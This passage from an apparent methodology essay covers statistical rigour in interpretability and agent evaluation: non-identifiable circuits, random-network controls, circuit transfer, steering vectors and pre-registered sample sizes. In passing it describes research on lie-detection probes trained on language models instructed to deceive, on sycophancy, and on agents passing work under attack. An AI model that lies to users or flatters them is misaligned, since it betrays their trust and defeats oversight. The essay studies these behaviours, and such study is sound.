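Even unlimited inputs can't identify the right circuit if several circuits reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. A model receives a 0 or a 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the model's behaviour. There are only two possible inputs, so more data can't show which of the three is the right circuit. The swap in step 2 would even suggest that neither component does anything, because when one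 is swapped, the other still supplies the 1.

A different intervention does identify the right circuit. If a researcher feeds the model a 0 but forces A to be 1, the model outputs 1, while the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

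Small trained networks have the same problem to a much greater degree. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network perfectly. Each had an average of 536 interpretations as a sequence of logical operations. None of the networks in their wider experiments had just one valid interpretation, and preferring the simplest circuit didn't narrow the choice to one. Larger networks had more interpretations, but networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, so it isn't clear what to expect of language models.

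Researchers can test why the Jaccard index is low by increasing the number of inputs. If the index keeps rising towards 1, sampling error was the main cause. If it levels off well below 1, the cause may be a mixture of templates or several equally good circuits. But a high index doesn't show that the circuit is the only one, because a search that always breaks ties the same way would return the same one of the 85 circuits every time. If half the searches select component A and the other half select B, keeping only the components that nearly every search selects would leave out both, even if the circuit needs one of them.

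Someone who only wants to predict or control the model may not care that more than one circuit is valid. But a paper that claims to have found *the* mechanism should report all the candidates that its evidence can't distinguish between.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to emotions. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond purely by chance. They wanted to show how easily the standard methods of the time could produce false positives.

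*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar check for AI, which is to run the whole analysis on networks that can't contain the supposed mechanism. The researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights, applies the same method to each, and calculates

p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one)/(B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value of 0.048. The paper uses 100 of them to test three findings from probes, which try to read a fact from a model's activations:

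- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the language model BERT beat guessing at whether a film review was positive, but on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.
- **Geography.** Probes could predict the coordinates of places fairly well from the word representations that enter the model Pythia-160m. The trained model's final layers still did significantly better than random layers on top of the same representations.

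Random layers preserve much of the information in the words themselves, so better-than-chance results don't show that the model has computed anything. For large models, the paper suggests controls that need less compute, such as resetting a single block of the network or shuffling the labels. None of these controls rules out non-identifiability, because a circuit can beat every random network and still be one of many that fit. The random networks also don't count as extra models when making a claim about language models in general.

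### Tests of a fixed circuit

In an earlier study, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested the quality of six published circuits, two of which engineers had built into models by hand. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about equally often. In the independence test, the performance of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's performance. In the minimality test, removing any of the circuit's connections should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added.

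| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating earlier text) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Greater-Than circuit beat the full model on only 7 per cent of inputs. About half of its connections, and about 20 per cent of the indirect object circuit's, could be removed without making the circuit less faithful to the model. Both circuits fall short of the ideal, but they are clearly not arbitrary, because they reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits with 90 per cent as many connections as the whole model.

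These tests don't repeat the search, so a circuit could pass all of them even if a search using other sentences would find a quite different circuit. Small samples also make the equivalence and independence tests easier to pass, because a circuit passes when the test finds no significant discrepancy. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.67, but its dataset had only 40 passages of text. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a test of that size would miss a real dependence.

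## How many models and tasks does a general interpretability claim need?

A circuit can pass every resampling test and still be just one circuit, found on one task in one model. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. Suppose a team finds twelve neurons that help a small model name the country where a landmark stands. The team could go on to make any of these claims:

| Claim | What the team has to sample |
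|---|---|
| These neurons affect the answer in this model | Inputs for this task, with careful interventions |
| They do the same job in many tasks | Task structures |
| Other models have neurons that do this job | Models, preferably from several families |

One model can be enough for the claim in the top row.

### What one model can establish

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence by Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Their example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the activations are associated with refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions. The claim that a certain change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt is counterfactual. It sits higher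 on the ladder and requires assumptions about what else stays fixed. A successful intervention doesn't show that the team has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new kinds of attack.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could interpret roughly half of them as claiming more than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes".

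Even a claim about one model needs the right intervention. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the preference by 24 per cent.

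This doesn't show that the neurons hold knowledge about capitals. When Yavuz gave them the values they had on other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, so the model relied on them without getting any detectable information about Paris or Stockholm from them. The similar values are probably also why the effect transferred so well to new questions.

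### Which models, and the same in what way?

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Trott argues that interpretability researchers usually want general conclusions but rarely say which population of models they are sampling. The available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and laboratories build them for their own purposes. A researcher who only wants to understand one widely used model can ignore this problem.

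Anyone else also has to decide what would count as the same mechanism in another model. Many studies look at attention heads, components that let a model draw on earlier words in a text. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so "layer 3, head 2" in one model has no natural counterpart in another. Trott proposes five ways in which two mechanisms can correspond:

| Correspondence | What the two mechanisms share |
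|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job |
| Position | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Timing | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Relations | They interact with other components in the same way |
| Configuration | They occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott considers a shared function the minimum. The other correspondences can hold or fail separately, so a paper that says another model has "the same circuit" should specify which of them hold.

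Trott tested two of them, timing and position, on "1-back" heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. The 36 models came from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same set of about 300 billion tokens. They covered four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds (the numbers that set a model's random starting values) at each size. Each model had saved copies from 16 points in training. For every head, Trott measured the average share of attention that went to the preceding token in sentences from ten English stories.

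In all four model sizes, the strongest 1-back attention rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, although it rose slightly earlier and higher in larger models. The position of the strongest heads was much less consistent than the timing. In the smallest models they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their relative depth was only loosely similar across sizes.

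The curves of attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Correlation is a fairly lenient test here, because if attention jumped from its lowest to its highest level at step 512 in one model and at step 1,000 in another, the two curves would still have a correlation of 0.87 over the 16 points. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, so the experiment doesn't show that they do the same job.

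### Nine seeds are not nine kinds of model

The nine Pythia models of one size share an architecture, a training set and a training procedure, so comparing them shows how much a result depends on the random seed, but not how much it depends on anything they share.

Suppose the effect of an intervention varies between model families with a standard deviation of 10 points, and between seeds within a family with a standard deviation of 5 points. With f families and s seeds from each, the squared standard error for models in general is 10²/f + 5²/(fs). A team that can afford nine models has these options:

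| Nine models | Standard error for models in general (points) |
|---|---|
| 9 seeds from 1 family | 10.1 |
| 3 seeds from each of 3 families | 6.0 |
| 1 seed from each of 9 families | 3.7 |

A team with nine seeds from one family would calculate a standard error of only 1.7 points, because its data contain no differences between families.

The lower bound for a result without exceptions also depends on how the study counts its models. If all 36 of Trott's models have 1-back heads, the lower bound on the share of models with these heads is 92 per cent when each model counts separately, 47 per cent when each size counts once, and 5 per cent when the whole Pythia family counts once.

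A finding can change with model size, which testing more seeds of one size would not reveal. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that help Pythia models interpret ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated", the word that shows the lamb is food. They then separated the two words with a phrase such as "kind of", or used a verb as the clue instead of an adjective. The heads they had found in the 14-million-parameter model worked poorly after these changes, while several heads in the 410-million-parameter model worked well.

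Models from one family may also resemble each other more than models from different families do. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.74 between the circuits that two Llama models of different sizes use for factual questions, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for models from different families. This is weak evidence for counting families before models, because the paper compares only one pair within a family and the figures depend on how its method matches components across models.

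Behavioural studies can cover many more models than interpretability studies because they don't have to examine the models' internals. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on stories in which a character holds a false belief. None fully accounted for the stories' effect on people, which is much stronger evidence for a general claim than a failure by one model.

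### Circuits that transfer, and circuits that don't

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each variant in up to three models. They then tested each circuit on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour less well than the circuit found on that variant, by more than the estimated noise.

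| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (who received the apple?) | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding (which object is in box D?) | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion (continue a repeated pattern) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A study of sequence completion alone would have found perfect transfer in all three models. Across all four tasks, only 43 of the 136 pairs (32 per cent) transferred both ways. That figure mostly reflects entity binding, which supplied three-quarters of the 136 pairs. Weighting the tasks equally raises it to about 50 per cent. The rates for individual tasks range from 14 to 100 per cent, so neither average is a good predictor of the rate for a fifth task.

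Some failures may be small, because any shortfall larger than the noise counts as a failure, but others are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant and 0.27 on the variant that asks for the eighth object, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit can work on two tasks without being a shared mechanism. They searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mixture of addition and entity binding. The resulting circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Only 28 per cent of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in both single-task circuits, so it was mostly a combination of two separate mechanisms.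 To show that one mechanism serves many tasks, researchers therefore need to find it on some tasks and test it on others.

Some circuits pass such a test. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement that also works on other templates, natural sentences and 36 new pairs of singular and plural verbs. It works less well when an adverb comes just before the verb. Activations from the other templates work in the simplest template, but not the reverse. A study that tested transfer in only one direction could have missed that failure.

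A circuit can also transfer better to some tasks than to others. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), circuits for one semantic relation worked better on closely related relations than on distant ones. A circuit found on a balanced mixture of relations had the strongest average effect (1.46, compared with 1.40 for circuits specific to each relation). This suggests that the relations share a large part of their circuits, although a search on a mixture can also combine separate mechanisms into one circuit.

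### Probes on 113 datasets

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept. In 2024 Bricken and colleagues reported, from a single dataset, that probes using these features did slightly better than ordinary probes.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The researchers did most of the work on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. When they used separate validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, they picked a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113. Including these probes among the options slightly lowered average performance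 on the test data.

How often these probes beat the ordinary ones depended on what the ordinary ones could use. The last column below shows the chance that a team with three randomly chosen datasets would see at least one win.

| Text available to the probes | Datasets where the sparse autoencoder wins | At least one win in three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Last token for both | 2.2% | 6% |
| Whole text for the sparse autoencoder, last token for the ordinary probe | 19.6% | 48% |
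| Whole text for both | 8.7% | 24% |

A team that used the unfair comparison in the middle row on three datasets would have about an even chance of finding a success to report. The percentages are less solid than a reader might expect from 113 datasets, because they match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, although Kantamneni and colleagues say they used 60 datasets for the whole-text comparison.

Additional datasets help most when they vary something the original dataset kept constant. One feature seemed to detect mentions of living rooms, scoring 0.99 on English sentences, where 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.64 on French translations, because it responded mainly to the English phrase. Another feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with a score of 0.82, but it responded mostly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human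 ones.

Joshi and colleagues argue that testing whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic requires examples where one changes and the other doesn't. They connect this to transportability, the theory of when a causal effect found in one setting should hold in another.

Lie detectors need this kind of variation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies from language models. The study trains a separate probe for each of four models on cases where the model had instructions to deceive, then tests the probes on three other kinds of lie, in which the model denies knowledge to a user who states a harmful intent, changes an answer for such a user, or misdescribes itself in a game.

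This design can expose a probe that detects only obedience to an instruction to lie. It is less suited to comparing kinds of lie, because the data cover only eight of the twelve combinations of model and kind of lie. Only the Llama model has data for all three kinds, so a difference between the game and the other lies could partly reflect differences between models. Two of the three kinds also involve a user with harmful intent and arguably share a structure.

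### Steering vectors across behaviours

A steering vector is the average difference between a model's activations on answers that show a behaviour and on answers that don't. Adding the vector to the activations should make the behaviour more common. Early studies reported promising average results for traits such as honesty and sycophancy.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and looked at individual questions as well as averages. Steering hardly worked for some behaviours, and in several datasets it pushed the model the wrong way on nearly half the questions.

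A team that tested steering on only two or three datasets could have been much too optimistic or too pessimistic about it, depending on which datasets they chose. Steering had a strong typical effect on a dataset about accepting correction, but on one about preferring immediate rewards, the questions tended to fall into two groups that responded differently.

Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77, or 0.59 when the prompts differed from those used to make the vectors. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, which is a good reason to test more behaviours before testing more models. But results from only two models are weak evidence about models in general.

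In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) later looked for the cause of unreliable steering across 36 datasets, using one of the same models. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the two kinds of answer cleanly. A researcher can check both before using a vector. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so in Trott's terms they corresponded in function but not in configuration.

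### Steering methods across models

For other methods, the choice of model matters a lot. DoLa is meant to make a model more truthful. It compares the model's final word probabilities with those from an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has risen. This assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. The original study tested DoLa only on the Llama 1 family.

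In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 26 to 32 per cent for Llama 1 and from 23 to 26 per cent for Pythia, stayed the same for five models, and fell by 2 to 5 points for the other three. On a second test, about news articles, Llama 1 improved again but Pythia got worse. Testing more sizes of Llama 1 instead of other families might only have made the method look more reliable. Da Silva and colleagues found that right and wrong answers tended to gain probability suddenly in the same layer, which is a likely reason why DoLa's comparison with earlier layers gave little help.

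Da Silva and colleagues also tested function vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families and 11 tasks. A function vector summarises how certain attention heads respond to examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites. Adding it to a prompt without examples should make the model do the task. With the original settings, only 20 per cent of the combinations of model and task reached at least 90 per cent of the accuracy that five examples give. Trying many settings and keeping the best raised this to an optimistic 52 per cent.

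In the original work on the model GPT-J, about ten heads were enough, but one Mistral model needed 128 heads before the vector had any useful effect on naming capitals. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear link between the methods' failures and the models' depth, number of heads, vocabulary size or other features they compared. Researchers therefore can't easily limit the claim to a class of models for which it is safe to make.

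### The case for studying a few models closely

One model is enough to show that a mechanism can exist. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, instead of counting on or carrying as a person would. This example refutes the idea that networks must do arithmetic as people do, but it doesn't show how common the method is. The paper lists work on a broader range of models among the field's open problems.

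Close study can also reveal what a broad survey would miss. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step riddles, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar but which requires the model to think of Simba first. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is Simba, made the model prefer "Simba". This kind of switch worked in 10 of 11 riddles for a Qwen model, 10 of 11 for a Llama model and 8 of 10 for a Gemma model. It never worked with random neurons. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer. Changing only the full group would not have revealed this redundancy, however many models were tested.

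Shared training pressures are another reason to expect a finding to recur. Every language model has to predict the next token from earlier ones, so components that directly help with this are likely to appear in many models. Trott suggests that researchers look for such components first, and chose 1-back heads partly for this reason. This makes them an easy case, as Trott acknowledges, and their consistency is little evidence that more complex mechanisms will also recur.

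The transfer failures don't affect existence proofs, but they limit the argument from training pressures. Every language model benefits from recalling facts and learning from examples, yet DoLa and function vectors, which build on these abilities, work in only some models. Models can solve the same problem in different layers, or with ten attention heads in one model and hundreds in another.

Yavuz's results fit both sides of the argument. The switch from the final answer to the intermediate one occurred in all three model families, as expected if models face shared pressures. But each group of neurons had a much weaker effect on other riddles than on rewordings of its own. Redundancy also differed between models. Separate subsets of neurons were each sufficient in 3 of 10 successful cases for Qwen and 7 of 8 for Gemma. The results support the claim that small models often solve such riddles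 in a way that this intervention can disrupt, but not a claim about any particular set of neurons. Even the broader claim rests on only three families, and finding no exception among them gives a lower bound of 37 per cent on the share of families that show the effect.

Automated tools may soon find circuits in every new model. Trott argues that researchers would still need a theory of how the models resemble each other and how they differ, though some might then see no need to generalise. Such tools would also make it much easier to sample models.

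### More models or more tasks?

If a study tests t tasks in each of m model families, the squared standard error of the average effect is

M/m + T/t + I/(mt).

M is the variance between model families, T is the variance between tasks, and I is the variance from particular combinations of family and task, such as a method that works on translation only in Llama. The table compares three designs with about 80 combinations each. T and I are each 100, a standard deviation of 10 points.

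| Design | Standard error if families differ by 10 points | Standard error if families differ by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 families, 40 tasks | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| 9 families, 9 tasks | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| 40 families, 2 tasks | 7.3 | 7.2 |

Two families are enough only if families hardly differ. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this may be nearly true for steering vectors, while Da Silva and colleagues' results suggest that it is not for function vectors. A team with a new method doesn't know which case applies, so the balanced design is the safest choice. It is never far from the best in this table, and it is the only design of the three that gives a usable estimate of both M and T.

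## How are minimum sample sizes fixed in advance?

Changing the number of structures after seeing the scores can spoil a result, even if the original number was sensible. A team might stop testing as soon as a difference becomes significant, or exclude the one structure where its tool failed on the grounds that it was an unfair test. If the tool has no effect and the team checks for one after each of five equal batches of data, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, it will report an effect about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a single test.

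Researchers can write down their hypotheses, sample sizes and decision rules in a dated record before they collect the data. This is called pre-specification, though many call it pre-registration, especially when researchers deposit the record in a public registry.

### What the record contains

Suppose a travel company's log contains 40 kinds of customer request, and a team wants to show that a planning tool helps the company's agent with most of them. The team puts the 40 kinds in random order and plans to test the first eight. Its record could look like this:

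| Item | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | The 40 kinds of request in last year's log |
| What counts as a separate, valid structure | Two booking clerks who have seen no scores agree that its steps differ from the others'. The marking program passes a correct solution and fails an agent that does nothing. |
| Minimum numbers | Eight structures planned, at least five valid. 80 tasks in each, at least 60 usable. |
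| Smallest effect of interest | 10 points, because a smaller gain would not pay for the tool |
| Test and decision rule | One-sided sign test at the 5 per cent level. An equal score counts as no improvement. |
| Stopping and exclusions | One run per task with the tool and one without. The team drops a task only after a fault outside the agent, such as a server failure. It can replace an invalid structure with the next on the list, but only before it sees any scores. |
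| If the minimum is missed | The team reports each structure separately and makes no claim about most kinds of request |

The two conditions on the marking program match checks in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026), an audit of the software that grades agents. The team can run both checks before it compares the agent with and without the tool, so a disappointing score can't influence the checks.

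The minimum of 60 tasks follows from the smallest effect of interest. If the tool changes the outcome on 30 per cent of tasks and adds 10 points on average, the agent has about a 91 per cent chance of scoring higher with the tool than without it on 60 tasks.

### When two structures prove invalid

Before running the agent, the team discovers that the program that marks refund tasks passes an agent that does nothing. The clerks also decide that changing a hotel booking takes the same steps as changing a flight. The team replaces refunds and hotel changes with the ninth and tenth kinds of request on its list, so it still has eight structures.

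If the team finds these problems only after seeing the scores, it can't add replacements and has six structures left. Six is above the minimum of five, but the test is harder to pass. The last column assumes that the tool really adds 10 points in every structure.

| Valid structures | Improvements needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 83% |
| 7 | 7 | 50% |
| 6 | 6 | 55% |
| 5 | 5 | 61% |
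| 4 or fewer | No result is enough | 0% |

A team that had planned only five structures would have three left, too few for any result to be significant. Spare structures are therefore worth including in the plan.

Excluding structures after seeing the scores could also reverse the result. Suppose seven structures are valid and the tool helps in five of them, which is far from significant. If the team then finds reasons to exclude the two failures, it has five improvements out of five and the test succeeds.

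### Four ways to justify a number

Researchers usually justify a sample size with a power calculation, which shows that the sample would probably detect the smallest effect of interest. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a user's requirements survive when one AI agent passes work to others. They calculated that 144 pairs of results would give their main comparison 80 per cent power to detect a difference of about 12 points. A smaller comparison, with 48 pairs, could detect a difference of 30 points or more.

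These figures treat the pairs as independent. The 144 pairs come from 48 tasks, each run under three kinds of attack, and the tasks consist of eight variants of each of six structures. If the intraclass correlation within a structure were just 0.1, the smallest detectable difference in the main comparison would rise from 12 points to about 20.

Chen and colleagues also warned that they had low power to test whether signing leaves the success rate unchanged, to within 5 points, when nobody attacks the system. To show this, the 90 per cent interval for the difference must lie between −5 and 5 points. With 48 tasks, that is possible only if the signed and unsigned versions give different results on at most two of them. If they differed on 10 per cent of tasks, the test would need about 340 tasks for 80 per cent power, even if signing made no difference on average. A failure to show equivalence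 is therefore not evidence that signing does harm.

If the team wants to estimate a quantity rather than answer a yes-or-no question, it is better to base the sample size on the precision it needs. Suppose success rates vary between structures with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the team measures each structure's rate accurately. It needs 18 structures to estimate the average rate to within 10 points, and 64 to estimate it to within 5.

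Limited resources are also a legitimate reason for choosing a sample size, and often the real one. Chen and colleagues listed successively smaller designs in advance, then used the speed of a pilot to determine which would fit into 20 hours of computing. For two models added later, they used a smaller design with 72 pairs in the main comparison, which by the same calculation can detect a difference of 16 to 18 points. A team that limits its sample for this reason should still state what its design can detect, because the sample may be too small even if the team could not have run a larger one.

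Sometimes a team can use every available case. Chen wanted a second language model to check 200 runs in which an agent had "collapsed" into a series of almost empty replies. The archive contained only 106 such runs, so Chen used them all, along with 106 normal runs for comparison. The 106 collapsed runs are still only a sample for a claim about how agents collapse in general.

A study can run thousands of episodes without justifying its number of tasks. Chen's main experiment had 4,320 episodes: 30 tasks, two languages for the simulated customer, six models playing the customer, four agents and three repetitions. Chen treats the task as the unit of analysis, so the sample size for a claim about other tasks is 30. A later experiment ran 3,240 new episodes on the same 30 tasks. According to Chen's power analysis, it had 85 per cent power to detect a difference of 4 points but only 17 per cent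 for a difference of about 1 point.

### Planning from an effect already observed

A power calculation needs an effect size, which researchers may be tempted to take from a pilot. In *Model Capacity Frontier*, Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026) simulated a crowd of about 12,000 people leaving a stadium. They compared versions with and without a language model that decides where people go, using the same settings for walking speed, spacing and other factors. Because the language model took a lot of resources, they ran it with only 16 combinations of settings.

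They chose 16 combinations because the weakest effect they had observed on their three measures was about 0.90, meaning that the average change was 0.9 times the standard deviation of the changes. If the true effect is that large, 16 combinations give 80 per cent power after a correction for three tests. If it is 0.5, power falls to about 28 per cent, and the study would need 45 combinations to reach 80 per cent.

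A small pilot can't distinguish between these cases. With eight combinations and an observed effect of 0.90, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0 to 1.7. If the true effect were 0.5, a pilot of that size would show 0.90 or more about one time in five. Teams are also more likely to continue after an encouraging pilot, so the effects they plan from tend to be too large. Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by using the weakest of their three effects. They describe the calculation as pilot-based but don't give the pilot's size.

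If the effect comes from the main data, the calculation is circular. An observed effect of 0.90 in 16 combinations always has a p-value of about 0.003, so the calculation would only repeat the result of the significance test. Using the smallest effect of interest avoids both problems, because the team can choose it without any data.

### A minimum for keeping a test

Some sample sizes depend on what the agents do. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a conventional program catches more faulty decisions than a language model does. They could compare the two only on faulty decisions, and nobody knew how many there would be. They decided in advance to make the comparison one of their confirmatory tests if there were at least 60 faulty decisions, and otherwise only to describe the result. They expected fewer than 60 but got 61. The counts for the two models added later were 4 and 11.

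The rule works because nobody can tell from the number of faulty decisions which checker did better. It also avoids making the other tests stricter. Chen and colleagues used the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. A test with only four pairs could never be significant, but including it as a third test would lower the first threshold from 0.025 to 0.0167.

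The rule doesn't set a minimum number of task structures. The 61 decisions come from at most 48 tasks, so at least 13 come from a task that had already supplied one. All the tasks come from the same six structures. For a claim about other kinds of task, a second condition, such as "at least ten faulty decisions in each of five structures", would be more useful than a higher total.

### Pilots, stopping and exclusions

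A pilot can safely influence the main study if it is used only to settle practical questions. Chen and colleagues ran theirs on six separate tasks, without calculating any effects or checking whether the answers were correct. To pass, among other conditions, no more than 10 per cent of the final answers could have an unreadable format. The first pilot failed because the model wrapped its answers in an extra label, so the researchers made the same software change for every method and ran the pilot again. They did not run a pilot for the two later models, one of which produced no usable list of requirements on 22 per cent of tasks, above the pilot's 10 per cent limit for that step.

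Chen used a pilot to decide whether part of an experiment was worth running. The experiment tested whether the simulated customer's language affects how often an agent collapses on airline tasks. In the pilot, one of the two planned agents never collapsed in 120 episodes. If the episodes were independent, its true rate could be at most about 2.5 per cent, which leaves little room to detect a change. Chen dropped that agent under a stopping rule written beforehand, which halved the experiment to 1,200 episodes. The study therefore no longer tested the effect on a model from another company. Although the rule was set in advance, Chen reports the change as a deviation because the final design differs from the planned one.

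Chen had also decided in advance that if the airline results didn't show the effect of language, the claim would cover only the original setting. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop using a search tool that keeps returning useless results, and whether an enforced stopping rule helps. Their commitment was stricter, since they would withdraw the claim that the rule helps if its main test failed for two of three small models.

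*Safety Under Scaffolding* shows how to separate early work by purpose. It used a first pilot of about 130 cases per configuration only to check that the software worked, and excluded the pilot data from the analysis. It used separate exploratory tests, with 50 cases per condition, to form hypotheses for a second phase, which had its own public registration. The second phase was supposed to use new questions, but all 600 of its questions were also in the main study. The paper did not run the registered tests for that phase, and it presents the phase's results as purely descriptive.

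The same study shows why exclusion rules need to be set before the results are seen. It dropped empty answers but kept unreadable multiple-choice answers and counted them as wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave unreadable answers 3.4 per cent of the time when it worked in a loop of reasoning and tool use, and 1.0 per cent when it answered directly. The loop lowered its score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers were counted as wrong, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were excluded. A team that chose the rule after seeing both results could have reported either one.

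Rules set in advance can't cover every problem. One of the study's registered benchmarks was meant to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but its 500 questions turned out to be about facts such as how language models work. The researchers registered a new set of questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a control. This is a good approach for any structure that proves invalid, because readers can see what changed and what happened to the original data.

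### How strong are the objections?

Thresholds such as 60 pairs are partly arbitrary. If two checkers disagree on 25 per cent of decisions, 59 pairs can detect a gap of 17.1 points and 61 pairs a gap of 16.9, so crossing the threshold barely changes what the test can detect. Chen and colleagues state what two of their other tests could detect, but not what this one could. The solution is to derive the threshold from the smallest effect of interest and to publish the estimate and its interval whether or not the sample reaches it. A somewhat arbitrary threshold fixed in advance is still better than one the team chooses after seeing the result.

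Private records are weaker evidence than public ones. Zhang and colleagues kept their plan and its amendments in one document that they only added to, but they say they never deposited it with a third party. They also admit that they left out one early result that their protocol required them to enter. For each version of their plan, Chen and colleagues computed a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash became public, so if the hash appears only with the results, readers still have to trust the plan's stated date. Depositing a plan in a registry takes little effort, so a team that wants others to rely on its minimum sample sizes has little excuse not to.

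Registering a plan doesn't make researchers follow it, as the second phase of *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows, but it lets readers compare the plan with the paper. Readers should also check when each part of a plan was written. Chen and colleagues wrote only the first three versions of their plan before running any model, and they already knew some of the results when they wrote most of the later ones. Each version still limited what they could do next, because it came before the runs or analysis it governed, but their choice of what to test was no longer independent of earlier findings.

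Exploratory work needs freedom, because researchers looking for a circuit can't name its components in advance. A plan that forced them to guess would be useless. But they can explore freely on some of the data and write a plan for the rest. With 12 templates, for example, they could use four to find a circuit and the other eight to test it.

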